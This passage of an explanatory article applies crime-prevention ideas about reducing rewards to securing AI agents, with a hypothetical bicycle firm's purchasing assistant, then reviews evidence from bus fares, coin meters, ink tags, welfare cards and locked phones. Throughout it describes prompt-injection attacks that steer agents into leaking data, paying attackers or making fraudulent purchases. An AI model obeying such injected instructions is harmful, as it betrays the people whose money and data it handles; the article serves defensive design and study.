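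The fake $3 developer licence that Zscaler found poses a similar problem for a shopping agent. A spending limit low enough to block it would also block many real purchases. Four models bought the licence in Zscaler's test. A limit would have kept their losses close to $3, but only better judgement could have stopped the purchases.

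## How can an agent be made less worth attacking?

A developer can remove valuables from an agent's reach, make them useless elsewhere if stolen, or limit what an attacker gains from a successful attack. Cornish and Clarke's catalogue lists five ways to reduce the rewards of crime: conceal targets, remove targets, identify property, disrupt markets and deny benefits. All five have counterparts for AI agents, but researchers have tested only a few, and some work mainly by making an attack harder or riskier.

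An invented example makes them easier to compare. A bicycle repair firm with ten employees uses an AI agent as a purchasing assistant, which reads suppliers' emails, compares prices on the web and orders parts. An attacker might want three things from it:

- the owner's mailbox, whose customer lists and payroll details someone might buy for $500
- a long-lived API key to the firm's cloud account, with which a thief could rent $2,000 worth of computing before the firm noticed the bill
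- a company card with a $5,000 limit

The most an attacker could take is $7,500. Real thieves would usually make less, since stolen access is hard to turn into money.

### Conceal targets

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives off-street parking and unmarked bullion trucks as examples of concealment. The bicycle firm could avoid telling outsiders that an assistant with a company card reads its email. This would cost almost nothing, and an attacker looking for profitable targets would be less likely to pick the firm out. But an attacker who got through could still take $7,500. Cornish and Clarke list concealment as a way to reduce rewards, but here it mostly makes a good target harder to find.

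Concealment does little against a malicious web page, because the page's author never has to choose a target. Attackers can also use AI to do their searching. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a 2025 attack in which someone published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for software developers. These versions used AI programs already installed on victims' machines to look for secrets, and collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines.

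Hiding information works better when the agent would otherwise give it to the people it deals with. An agent that pays for web services may send personal data along with the payment. *Hardening x402* (2026) describes software that removes this data before the agent pays. A seller who never receives the data cannot misuse it or lose it to a thief.

### Remove targets

Prepaid phone cards reduced the need to keep coins in public telephones, which gave thieves less reason to break into them. A credential broker similarly gives attackers less reason to target an agent. This separate service holds the agent's keys and makes authorised calls for it, so the agent never receives the keys.

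*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a simple way to keep keys away from agents in healthcare. The agent sends its request, without a key, to a proxy running beside it. The proxy checks that the destination is on an approved list, limits the number and size of requests, adds the key, forwards the request and returns the answer. An attacker who takes over the agent can still use the proxy but cannot copy the keys.

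Hartman, in *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy*, proposes splitting the broker in two. The agent proves its identity and describes what it needs to do. One part of the broker, which has no access to keys, decides whether to allow the request. The other part can issue keys, but only with a signed approval from the first. An attacker would have to break into both parts to approve a request and collect the key.

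In this version the agent receives a token that works for one narrow purpose and soon expires. Hartman's example is an agent that monitors a company's cloud systems and needs four services. It would normally hold four long-lived keys, all of which an attacker could steal. With the broker, the attacker would find a single token for reading performance data, valid for 60 seconds. That lifetime may be too optimistic, since *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) gives 900 seconds as the minimum for some cloud tokens. An automated attack could do a lot in 15 minutes, but only what the token permits.

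Some evidence on how well brokers work comes from a company that sells one. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, tested Corvic AI's credential vault by running code where an agent's code would run. They looked for the key in files, settings and outgoing requests, and checked whether the vault would send it to the wrong website. All 16 checks passed, including one in which a request to GitHub, a site for storing code, succeeded while the key stayed hidden. In a separate test of whether the connections worked, the vault put a key in the wrong part of a request to an economic data service, which rejected the request. Nothing leaked, but an agent could not have retrieved the data.

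Sixteen checks cannot show how often a vault would fail in practice. Kenney and colleagues also rated eight threats on a scale up to 25, using their own judgement. They thought the vault reduced the rating for secrets pasted into prompts from 25 to 4, and the rating for prompt injection from 25 to 12. But they lowered the rating for keys with too many permissions only from 20 to 15, because hiding a key does not change what it can do.

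If the bicycle firm's broker forwards every request the key permits, an attacker can get the assistant to rent $2,000 worth of computing without seeing the key. If the broker only lets the assistant look up stock levels, the attacker gets nothing worth selling. But the firm would then have to set up each new service before the assistant could use it. The broker would also become a target, especially if it held keys for many firms.

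McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, recommends this narrower arrangement for a company's most sensitive services. The agent chooses a tool and fills in a few details, but ordinary software writes the request. If the agent writes the request itself, an attacker may be able to make it send the key to the wrong place. The drawback is that the agent cannot improvise. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) presents a similar prototype, which gives the agent permission for a specific action but no key to copy. This permission resembles the capabilities that Hardy preferred for the Tymshare compiler.

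Many agents still use keys that stay the same until someone replaces them. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Of these servers, 53% relied on such keys, and only 8.5% used OAuth, a standard for granting limited access. A separate search of public GitHub pages found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, of which 2,117 were valid.

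Data minimisation applies the same idea to information. The bicycle firm could give the assistant its own mailbox for suppliers and delete messages after 90 days. This might reduce the value of the stolen mail from $500 to $50. But staff would have to forward messages that suppliers sent to the old address, and the assistant could no longer look up last year's prices, so it might easily overpay. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, in one practitioner's year of running agents inside a company, those with too little access made decisions based on incomplete information.

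### Identify property

The Victorian Government in Australia defines "identifying property" as marking things to make them traceable or less valuable to an offender. Most API keys are unmarked, since they work for anyone who has a copy. Developers can make a stolen copy less valuable by binding the key or token to one device or program.

Google has reduced the value of stealing cookies, the small files that keep people logged in to websites. Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) describe the method in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*. The Chrome browser creates a pair of cryptographic keys in the computer's security chip, and the private key cannot leave the machine. The website then issues cookies that expire quickly, and Chrome must prove it still has the private key to get a new one. Malware can copy a cookie, but the copy soon stops working and the thief cannot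 renew it.

Google observed "a significant reduction in session theft" for the protected sessions, but gave no figure and did not say whether the thieves had switched to unprotected sessions. Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026) announced in May that the protection was on by default for business users of Chrome on Windows.

Ganesan has designed something similar for agents but has not built a full version. A separate program keeps a different key for each service in secure hardware. The software running the agent takes the service's address from the actual connection, so a web page cannot trick the language model into logging in to an impostor. The owner also signs a statement of what the agent may do, and the program keeps a signed record of each request it allows or refuses.

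If the bicycle firm tied its cloud key to the office computer, a thief could not use a copy of the key on another computer. But anyone who could steer the assistant could still rent the same $2,000 worth of computing if the key allowed it. The inconvenience is small, since someone only has to register a new computer when the old one breaks.

### Disrupt markets

Police can make stolen goods harder to sell by monitoring pawn shops. Criminals also bundle, trade or sell access to accounts through stolen logins, according to Ackerman and colleagues. Buyers will probably pay less for access that could stop working at any moment, so cancelling leaked keys quickly may hurt the criminals who sell them as well as those who use them.

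GitLab's *Automatic response to leaked secrets* explains how this can work on GitLab, another site for storing code. When a scanner finds a key in published code, GitLab sends a signed message to the company that issued the key. The company checks the signature and can then cancel the key without waiting for its owner. ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* describes a test in which the author deliberately published a key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. With scanning switched on, AWS restricted the key after 22 seconds. With scanning off, which is GitLab's default, nothing happened.

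Revoking a leaked key quickly matters because other people are looking for leaked keys too. Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* (2026) reports an experiment in which the company placed decoy AWS keys on three code-sharing sites. In the first hour, visitors used the one on GitHub 43 times and the one on GitLab twice. Nobody used the one on Bitbucket for 48 hours. Some of those visitors may have been security researchers, but the owner of a real key could not count on that. Truffle Security also built a tool that revoked a leaked GitHub key 12 seconds after it was published.

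Owners are slow to revoke leaked keys. Truffle Security found about 22,000 working secrets on GitLab and Bitbucket, and reported them to users and to companies that could help revoke them. Six months later, 80.9% still worked. Some developers had only deleted the key from the current version of a file, which leaves it in the file's history and still valid. AWS keys leaked on GitHub were about four times as likely to be revoked as those leaked on the other two sites. A plausible reason is that GitHub automatically reports leaked keys to the companies that issued them, although its users may also be more careful.

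Scanners would help the bicycle firm only if its key appeared somewhere they scan. That could happen, because Ganesan describes attackers making coding agents post secrets on the site where the agents were working. AWS might then cancel the key before a thief could spend much of the $2,000. But a thief who received the key in a private message could keep using it until the firm noticed. Even when revocation works, the assistant can't check the stock until someone installs a new key.

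### Deny benefits

Shops attach ink tags to clothes so that a thief who tears one off ruins the garment. The thief may still escape with the garment, but it is no longer worth wearing or selling.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) uses the example of a customer-service worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. Some customers will lie to the worker, and others may make threats. The employer gives the worker rules but expects some of these customers to succeed anyway, so its software limits how much the worker can refund. OpenAI recommends placing an agent under the same controls as a person in a similar job.

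The comparison makes sense because the most effective injections now resemble the tricks that people use on each other. One email from 2025 posed as a routine message about a company restructuring and told the recipient's AI assistant to submit an employee's details to an outside system. In testing, it worked half the time. But a limit that suits a person may be too high for an agent. With a limit of $50 per customer, a worker who handles 40 customers a day can lose at most $2,000, while an agent that handles 4,000 could lose $200,000, so the agent also needs a limit on the total.

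Payment companies have built more limited substitutes for a card number. Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a token that refers to a customer's card without revealing its number. The agent creates the token for one seller, with a maximum amount and an expiry date, and can cancel it at any time. A thief who copied the token would have no card number to use at other shops. American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* explains that Stripe can also supply tokens from Visa or Mastercard that work at many sellers. These are more convenient, but would probably be worth more to a thief.

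In Stripe's instructions, the agent sets the token's maximum to match the price of the purchase. This stops the seller from charging more later, but if an attacker persuades the bicycle firm's assistant to place a $4,000 order, the assistant could create a token for $4,000. The firm would do better to have its accounting software create the tokens, only for approved suppliers and for no more than $300 a day in total. If the owner checks the orders every evening, the most an attacker could take falls from $5,000 to $300. To collect the money, the attacker would also need to be an approved supplier or have taken over a supplier's account. However, the owner would have to approve each new supplier and every large order, such as a $900 repair stand.

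Developers can forget to set limits. The security document for Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of rules for purchases by AI agents, calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible". It relies instead on constraints, such as a list of permitted sellers and a maximum price, to limit the worst loss. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, found that one of the protocol's two sample shopping agents set no constraints. A firm that copied that agent would have no such limit, and attackers can still steer an agent with limits into a bad purchase within them.

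Fixed rules could prevent some bad purchases too. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models a client's money to spend, and nine fell for a seller's trap at least once. In 79% of these cases, the seller had charged twice or asked for more than the list price. Payment software could check for both without understanding the purchase. The researchers estimated that the models wasted $21.00 to $70.80 of every $100, but this includes the cost of failed tasks and poor answers, so most of it may not be due to dishonest sellers.

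A delay gives the owner a chance to catch what the rules miss. If the bicycle firm held every payment for a day, the owner could cancel a fraudulent order before the attacker received anything, but the parts would arrive a day later. The delay would only help if someone checked the orders. Reversible payments allow more time, but reversing one doesn't always stop the attacker from benefiting. If the attacker has already received a gift card, they may keep it while the seller bears the loss.

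Actions other than payments can also be reversible. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a case in which someone lost a database along with its backup, and recommends keeping the means of recovery out of the agent's reach. An attacker who deleted a firm's records and demanded a ransom would then have much less to sell back. A backup would not discourage an attacker who only wanted to cause trouble.

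### Separating secrets from strangers

The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combined ability to access private data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. An attacker can put instructions in the content that lead the agent to find the data and send it out. Removing any one of the three abilities blocks this kind of theft.

Meta's Agents Rule of Two is broader because it also covers attacks that steal no data, such as making an unwanted purchase. As McKerchar summarises it, an agent should be able to do no more than two of three things, which are processing untrusted input, accessing sensitive systems, and changing things outside itself. The bicycle firm's assistant does all three and would find it hard to do its job with only two. McKerchar acknowledges that people usually want agents with all three abilities, and that trial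 projects have failed because the agents were too restricted.

A way for data to leak is also easy to overlook when it seems harmless. Willison (2026) describes how Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send email to its user's own inbox without approval, and how images displayed in those emails could reveal data to an attacker.

Opening a web address can also leak data, because the address can contain a name or a document title, which the website's owner can read. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how the company's Safe Url system tries to prevent this. OpenAI's crawler builds an index of public web addresses without access to anyone's conversations, so an address that contains someone's private data is unlikely to be in it. Before the agent opens an address, Safe Url checks whether that exact address is in the index. If it isn't, the system tells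 the agent to try another website or asks the user for permission. A list of trusted websites would be less effective, because a trusted site may redirect visitors to an untrusted one.

Safe Url interrupts people opening an ordinary page that the crawler hasn't visited. OpenAI also asks users to confirm every link to websites that have asked it not to catalogue them. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, calls the system a significant improvement but warns that small amounts of data can still leak.

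*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes six ways to keep untrusted text from causing harmful actions. In one, called plan-then-execute, the agent decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted text, and cannot add others later. The bicycle firm's assistant might plan to read two suppliers' price lists, compare the prices of brake pads and order 20 pairs from the cheaper supplier. If a price list contained a hidden instruction to email the customer records to someone, the assistant could not follow it, because sending email is not in the plan.

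The disadvantage is that the agent can't respond to surprises. If a supplier has run out of brake pads and suggests another model, the assistant has to stop and make a new plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email assistant would lose little, since the emails it reads should seldom determine what kind of action it takes. An agent that analyses a database would lose more, because it could no longer use the results to decide whether to search again.

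A plan also has to be binding. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested agents that used a plan only as guidance, and attacks still succeeded 79% of the time on average, compared with 91% for agents without a plan. Even a binding plan doesn't protect details such as where a payment goes. In an example from Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, an invoice contains an attacker's bank account number, so an agent that follows its plan to pay the invoice will pay the attacker.

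To prevent this, Girrens and Wang built an agent that tracks where each piece of information came from and does not use untrusted information in sensitive actions. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for agents, none of the attacks succeeded. But turning on these checks reduced the agent's usefulness score from 53% to 29%, largely because many ordinary tasks depend on outside information. The bicycle firm could avoid part of this problem if the owner kept a list of suppliers' account numbers, so that the assistant never needed to take one from an invoice.

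Another pattern, the dual LLM, uses two language models. One can use tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a second model that has no tools. If the assistant needs a price from a supplier's email, the second model finds it and ordinary software stores it under a label such as PRICE. The first model can then put PRICE into an order form without seeing the price itself. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves, for a formal model of this design, that an injection cannot add an action but can make an answer wrong. A supplier could not make the assistant email the customer list, but might win an order by making the second model report a false price.

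The first model may also miss useful information. If the supplier's email mentions a half-price sale next week, the first model won't wait for it. Some jobs can't be divided this way, because the first model sometimes has to read a document to choose its next step. McKerchar wrote in 2026 that none of the mainstream agent products had adopted dual LLMs or similar designs. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) reports that nobody has tested how well such separation works for agents that write software, which often read documents containing commands they should run.

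### Reward, effort or risk

The table shows each measure applied to the bicycle firm's assistant. In the last three rows, the firm already has the smaller mailbox, the narrow broker and the payment limits.

| Measure | Could take before | Could take after | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping quiet about the assistant | $7,500 in total | $7,500 | More effort |
| Broker that only allows stock look-ups | $2,000 with the key | $0 | Less reward |
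| Separate mailbox with 90 days of mail | $500 from the mailbox | $50 | Less reward |
| Key bound to one computer | $2,000 with the key | $0 with a copy, $2,000 through the assistant | Less reward |
| Automatic revocation | $2,000 with the key | Very little if scanners find it, otherwise $2,000 | Less reward |
| Approved suppliers and $300 a day | $5,000 with the card | $300 | Less reward |
| One-day delay | $300 in payments | $0 if the owner notices, otherwise $300 | Less reward, more risk |
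| Checking web addresses | $50 from the mailbox | $50 if the attacker finds another way out | More effort |
| Plan-then-execute or dual LLM | $350 in total | Up to $350 if the attacker can alter the details | More effort |

Safe Url resembles what Cornish and Clarke call screening exits, such as electronic tags that set off an alarm at a shop door. They list these under increasing effort, because the goods are still worth stealing. The two design patterns, and rules that check an agent's actions from outside the model, also leave the valuables in place but make them harder to reach. In tests in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), one such rule-based system cut the attack success rate from 98.3% to 7.7%, but wrongly refused 11.1% of legitimate actions. Giving the agent less discretion also helps. In *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), removing either the agent's general permission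 to complete purchases or the time pressure in its instructions lowered the success rate of attacks that induced purchases by 12 to 17 percentage points.

Other measures mainly raise the attacker's risk of being caught. Hartman suggests planting fake keys beside an agent's real tokens, so that using a fake key sets off an alarm and the broker cancels the agent's access. Asking a person to approve important actions also increases the chance of catching an attacker, but McKerchar warns that people who see too many requests will approve them without looking.

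These categories don't determine how well a measure lasts. Hardening an agent and binding it to a plan both increase the attacker's effort, but a hardened agent may eventually fail after hundreds of attempts, while a binding plan excludes the same actions however many times an attacker tries. A spending limit reduces the reward only as long as an attacker can't get the agent to raise the limit.

Together, the smaller mailbox, the narrow broker and the payment limits cut the most an attacker could take from $7,500 to $350. That may still be enough to attract one. If an attempt costs two cents, attacking the original assistant would pay if it worked more than once in 375,000 tries, and attacking the protected one would pay if it worked more than once in 17,500. Only an attacker who could pose as an approved supplier could collect most of the $350.

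## Does removing the reward reduce crime?

Crime has usually fallen when its reward disappeared. Robberies of New York bus drivers almost stopped once the drivers no longer carried change, and burglaries on an English housing estate fell by three-quarters after a project that included removing coin-fed meters. Other measures were often introduced at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of each fall came from removing the reward. A study of welfare payments in Missouri handles that problem best, but it found no clear effect on robbery, the crime one might most expect to fall. The trade in stolen phones shows that thieves can sometimes restore the reward.

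### Exact fares on the buses

In the 1960s, American bus drivers carried cash to give passengers change. In May 1968, a robber shot a driver in Washington, D.C., and eight days later someone murdered another driver. Washington soon introduced a system in which drivers didn't carry change, and many cities followed. New York began requiring exact fares in August 1969.

*The Impact of Police Activity on Crime* (Chaiken, Lawless and Stevenson, 1974) reports that bus robberies in New York rose from almost none in early 1968 to 67 a month just before the city introduced exact fares. Afterwards there were never more than seven a month. The paper also cites a 1969 Stanford Research Institute study of 15 cities with exact fares, in which monthly bus robberies fell by 98% on average.

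These are simple before-and-after counts, and some used only one month as the "before" period. Cities were also likely to act when robberies were unusually high, so some of the fall might have happened anyway. But that would hardly explain a fall of 98% across 15 cities, so exact fares almost certainly ended most robberies of bus drivers.

It is less certain what the robbers did next. Subway robberies in New York grew by 46% a year before exact fares and by 92% a year afterward. A transit patrolman told *The New York Times* that the people who used to hold up buses and taxis were now robbing the subway's change booths.

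Chaiken and colleagues thought the patrolman was only partly right. They fitted a trend to subway robberies between 1965 and 1971, leaving out the period when bus robberies were common, and found steady growth of about 56% a year. During the omitted period, subway robberies were below this trend, but the total for buses and subways was above it. After exact fares came in, subway robberies returned roughly to the trend.

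This suggests that two groups had been robbing buses. One group was subway robbers who had found buses easier to rob and went back to the subway when bus robbery stopped paying. The other group had not come from the subway, and most of their robberies don't seem to have moved there, because the increase in subway robberies in 1969 was only a fraction of the fall in bus robberies.

The argument depends heavily on the trend in subway robberies. At 56% growth a year, robberies more than double in two years, and Chaiken and colleagues could not satisfactorily explain that growth. If it would otherwise have slowed by 1970, more of the later subway robberies could have been displaced from buses. Some robbers may also have switched to taxis. Taxi robberies rose in the three months after exact fares began, while the combined total for buses and subways fell slightly, but Chaiken and colleagues called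 the evidence for such a switch "marginal at best".

Chaiken and colleagues also noticed that when a few people showed that robbing buses was safe and profitable, others copied them. Once buses required exact fares, people could see that robbery had become less profitable, which may have deterred them for a while even where there was still something to steal. Chaiken and colleagues expected some of this crime to return later in another form, so results from the first few months after a reward is removed may make the change look more effective than it is.

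### Coin meters at Kirkholt

Many homes on the Kirkholt estate, near Rochdale in northern England, had gas or electricity meters that took coins. The coins stayed in the meter until someone came to collect them, so a burglar could be fairly sure of finding cash. In 1985 burglars broke into about a quarter of the estate's 2,280 homes. They took money from a meter in about half of the burglaries, and in 27% they took nothing else.

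*The Kirkholt Burglary Prevention Project, Rochdale* (Forrester, Chatterton and Pease, 1988) describes how, from 1987, the police, the probation service and university researchers tried to stop burglars returning to the same homes. The fuel companies replaced victims' coin meters with token meters or offered another way to pay. Victims also got better locks and had their valuables marked, and their nearest neighbours agreed to watch the house.

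*The Kirkholt Burglary Prevention Project* (Forrester, Frenz and colleagues, 1990) reports results over three years. The last two columns of this table are estimates that combine the report's yearly totals with the share of victims who lost meter cash. The share in the first row comes from burglaries between January and June 1986.

| March to February | Burglaries | Share with meter cash stolen | With meter cash | Without meter cash |
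|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986–87 (before) | 526 | 48% | About 250 | About 275 |
| 1987–88 | 223 | 22% | About 50 | About 175 |
| 1988–89 | 167 | 2% | About 3 | About 165 |
| 1989–90 | 132 | 1% | About 1 | About 130 |

Thefts from coin meters almost disappeared, as expected once most of the meters had gone. Burglaries without meter cash (last column) also fell, by about half. They would have risen if burglars had gone on breaking into homes at the same rate and taken televisions instead. The share of burglaries involving televisions, video recorders and similar goods rose from 33% to 43%, but their number fell from about 174 a year to 57 because there were far fewer burglaries overall.

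The locks and the watchful neighbours could explain much of the fall in burglaries. Forrester and colleagues wrote that they could not tell which measures had worked. Burglaries in which thieves took meter cash made up almost two-thirds of the fall, but better locks would probably have prevented some of those too.

The share of burglaries that took place on a Wednesday or Thursday, when thefts from meters were most common, fell from 36% in early 1986 to 23% in the project's first year. New locks would protect a house equally well every day, so this change suggests that removing the meters had an effect. It doesn't show how many burglaries their removal prevented.

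The average loss of cash and goods per burglary rose from £190 in 1986 to £396 in 1989–90, and Forrester and colleagues suggested that the remaining burglars were more professional. The estate's total loss still fell. Multiplying the average loss by the number of burglaries gives about £100,000 in the year before the project and £52,000 in its third year.

There was little sign that burglars had moved to other neighbourhoods. Of the convicted local burglars interviewed, 63% had travelled less than a mile from home to the burglary they were asked about, so any displacement should have been visible nearby. In 1987 Kirkholt had 195 fewer burglaries than in 1986, while the rest of the police sub-division had 37 more. Even if all 37 had moved from Kirkholt, they would offset less than a fifth of its reduction. By 1989 burglaries had fallen by 72% in Kirkholt and by 24% in the surrounding area.

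The comparison would miss a small amount of displacement, because the surrounding area had almost 3,000 burglaries a year. It could also miss displacement if burglary there would have fallen in 1987 without the project.

### Ink tags

The evidence on ink tags, which ruin a garment if a thief tears them off, is much weaker. *Reducing the rewards of shoplifting* (DiLonardo and Clarke, 1996) describes two small studies in a chain of more than 1,000 American women's clothing shops. Both measured shortage, the value of stock that is listed in a shop's accounts but missing from the shop.

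In the first study, 14 new shops opened with ink tags. Their shortage averaged 1.49% of sales, compared with 1.74% across the chain. DiLonardo and Clarke point out that these shops could have lost less because they were new or differed from the rest of the chain in other ways.

In the second study, four shops with high inventory shortages replaced electronic tags with ink tags. Electronic tags raise a thief's risk of being caught but leave the garment worth stealing, so the study is close to a direct comparison between raising risk and removing reward. Over the following year, the shortage fell by 42% in dollars, and from 4.5% to 2.4% as a share of sales.

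The fall could have several other causes. The chain had chosen shops with unusually high shortages, which might have fallen anyway. Shortage also includes theft by employees and mistakes in the accounts. When managers introduced the tags, they also started counting them every week, which may have discouraged staff from stealing even if the ink did not deter shoplifters. Neither study checked whether shoplifters had moved to other shops.

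Few people have tried to improve on this evidence. *A systematic review of tagging as a method to reduce theft* (Sidebottom, Thornton and colleagues, 2017) found eight studies that measured the effects of shop tags, and only the one described above was about ink. The review's summary gives the 42% fall as a result from 14 shops, although it came from the four that had switched. The review concluded that it was hard to tell how well tags of any kind reduce theft.

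The benefit may also wear off. A Swedish company introduced the first ink tags in Europe in the 1980s, but shoplifters soon learned to defeat them and the product failed. The American chain used an improved design, but after five years DiLonardo and Clarke saw signs that the tags were becoming slightly less effective, possibly because shoplifters were getting better at removing them.

### Welfare payments without cheques

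Missouri used to send welfare payments as paper cheques. Many recipients had no bank account, so they cashed their cheques at a shop and carried all the money home. Between June 1997 and May 1998, the state replaced the cheques with a payment card. Recipients could still withdraw cash, but they no longer had to take it all at once.

Counties switched in eight groups at different times, so Wright, Tekin and colleagues (2014), in *Less Cash, Less Crime*, could compare the change in crime in counties that had switched with the change over the same months in counties that had not. This is a much stronger design than a before-and-after count, because a statewide fall in crime would affect both sets of counties. They also allowed each county to have its own crime trend. The state wanted to reduce fraud and make benefits easier and less embarrassing to use, so counties probably didn't switch because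 of changes in crime.

They estimated that the cards reduced recorded crime by 9.8%, or about 30 crimes a month in a county of average size. Wright, Tekin and colleagues (2017), in *Less Cash, Less Crime*, the published version, added counties in neighbouring states and put the fall at 9.2%. The original estimates for individual crimes were uneven:

| Crime | Estimated change | Clear of chance? |
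|---|---|---|
| Burglary | −7.9% | Yes |
| Larceny (theft without force or a break-in) | −9.6% | Yes |
| Assault | −12.5% | Yes |
| Robbery | Small increase | No |
| Motor vehicle theft | Small increase | No |

The robbery result does not support Wright and colleagues' argument that people who had just cashed cheques were attractive to robbers. Their explanation is that most Missouri counties are rural and have few or no robberies, which makes an effect hard to detect. When they counted only St. Louis and Kansas City as having switched, the estimate for robbery became negative, but it was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for each county's own trend.

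They explain the fall in assaults by suggesting that robberies and thefts lead to revenge attacks. This is plausible, but it is strange to find a clear fall in assaults but not in robberies. Some of the assaults may have had nothing to do with cash.

Wright and colleagues also looked at reported rape, which they expected not to change because its motive is rarely money. They found no statistically significant change and took this as support for their theory. However, the estimated fall was 17%, larger than the fall in overall crime. The estimate was also too imprecise to show that crimes without a financial motive had stayed the same.

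To look for displacement, they ran three checks on whether offenders had crossed into counties that still used cheques:

- They left out counties on either side of the boundary between cheques and cards. Most of the estimates still showed a fall, but with fewer counties only the one for burglary was statistically significant.
- They took account of whether a neighbouring county had switched, and total crime still fell by 10.2%.
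- They tested directly whether crime rose in a county when its neighbour switched, and found no sign that it did.

These checks make it unlikely that much crime moved between counties, but they would not detect a robber who moved a few streets to find someone else carrying cash. Total crime fell, however, so offenders cannot have replaced every lost opportunity with another crime in the same county, unless the new crimes went unreported or were types the study didn't count. The overall fall is therefore better evidence against displacement than the checks at county borders, though mainly for the short run, since every county had switched within a year.

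### Locked phones and the people who unlock them

Modern smartphones have a kill switch, which lets the owner make a lost phone useless to anyone else. Apple's version, Activation Lock, is meant to stop a thief from setting up a stolen iPhone as a new one. If it worked perfectly, a stolen iPhone would be worth no more than its parts.

London's thieves had a way around it, according to The News International's *Apple teams up with London police to crack down on iPhone theft* (2026). Illicit software could wipe stolen iPhones so that dealers could sell them abroad as if new. The Metropolitan Police shared information with Apple about what happened to stolen phones, and Apple used it to identify and block the software. In June 2026 the head of the force, Mark Rowley, said that thieves had failed to reset the vast majority of phones stolen in recent weeks, and that "if stolen phones cannot be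 reactivated, their value collapses."

In the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026), London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, puts the trade in stolen phones at £50 million a year. That would be about £700 for each phone theft or robbery recorded in 2025.

Phone crime was already falling when Apple strengthened its security in 2026. The police recorded 81,439 phone thefts and robberies in 2024 and 71,867 in 2025, a fall of 12%. Between January and August 2026 they recorded 39,793 offences, 19% fewer than in the same months of 2025. If the fall had continued at 12%, there would have been about 43,400. Apple's change could explain the difference of about 3,600, but so could several other things.

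The police were also chasing thieves with drones and fast electric bikes, and in September 2026 they made more than 700 arrests. CBS News' *London police use tech to tackle masked phone snatchers* reports that the police credited a dedicated task force for the fall in snatches by thieves on bikes and mopeds. Tahir's (2026) *How London police stole a march on the rampant phone theft* reports that the police had broken up a gang responsible for 40% of the offences. If nobody took the gang's place, its removal alone could explain the whole fall.

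If Apple's change was responsible, thefts of iPhones should have fallen more than thefts of other phones. The police totals combine the two, so they can't show whether this happened. The "four-year low" in the police announcement compares only August totals. August 2026 had 3,963 offences, the fewest for any August since 2022, when there were 3,311.

Some thieves are already trying to get around the new security. The Metropolitan Police say early data show that criminals increasingly pose as a trusted organisation and ask the owner of a stolen phone for the password that unlocks it. Others threaten the owner. This is tactical displacement, since the thief still wants the phone but uses a different method to make it valuable. A phone that nobody can unlock may still be worth something, because London's middlemen also break stolen phones up for parts.

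### When the reward stays away

The successful cases have several things in common, but five cases are too few to establish a rule. Successes are also easier to find than failures, because people are more likely to write about a project that worked.

| Case | How offenders could know | How they could recover the reward | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fares | Public rule for passengers | No obvious way | City bus systems |
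| Coin meters | Word of mouth, or finding no meter | No obvious way | Burgled homes first, later most of the estate |
| Ink tags | Warning printed on the tag | Removing the tag without breaking it | Some shops in one chain |
| Welfare cards | Visible change in how people were paid | Robbing someone who has withdrawn cash | Whole state within a year |
| Locked phones | Lower prices from dealers | Reset software, the owner's password or parts | iPhones |

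Offenders can respond only to a change they know about. *Situational measures and mechanisms*, a textbook chapter on crime prevention, notes that Clarke had changed the heading "reducing the reward" to "reducing anticipated rewards" by 1997. A bus robber could learn about exact-fare rules by taking a bus. Someone attacking an AI agent usually can't see whether a credential broker holds the agent's keys. The developer could announce it, as the maker of an ink tag does by printing a warning on the tag, but an attacker may suspect a bluff.

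Mistaken beliefs can also help defenders. In 1965 New York put many more police on the subway between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Chaiken and colleagues found that serious crime also fell during the day, when the number of police had not changed, and took about eight months to return to its earlier level. They thought offenders had heard about the extra police but not their hours. Such a diffusion of benefits might also protect agents that still carry keys, at least until an attacker found one of those agents.

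The phone thefts show that thieves may target whoever can restore the reward. A locked phone regains its value when the owner gives away the password, so thieves now pressure the owner. Similarly, if a stolen key works on only one computer, the thief might try to persuade the agent or an employee to register a second one. Exact fares may have worked so well partly because nobody could restore the change that bus drivers no longer carried.

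None of these studies tested how widely a reward has to be removed to reduce crime. At Kirkholt, meter cash was still involved in 22% of burglaries in the first year, but in 2% by the second, after the fuel companies had removed more of the meters. This is consistent with burglars continuing to take coins wherever they could find them.

Attackers who can try many agents cheaply would have even more reason to keep looking. Suppose nine out of ten agents have no key worth stealing and the tenth has one worth $2,000, so the average prize is $200. If each attempt costs two cents, attackers profit on average if more than one attempt in 10,000 works. A bus robber with a one-in-ten chance of finding any cash would have risked arrest on every attempt.

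## What do offenders do when a target stops paying?

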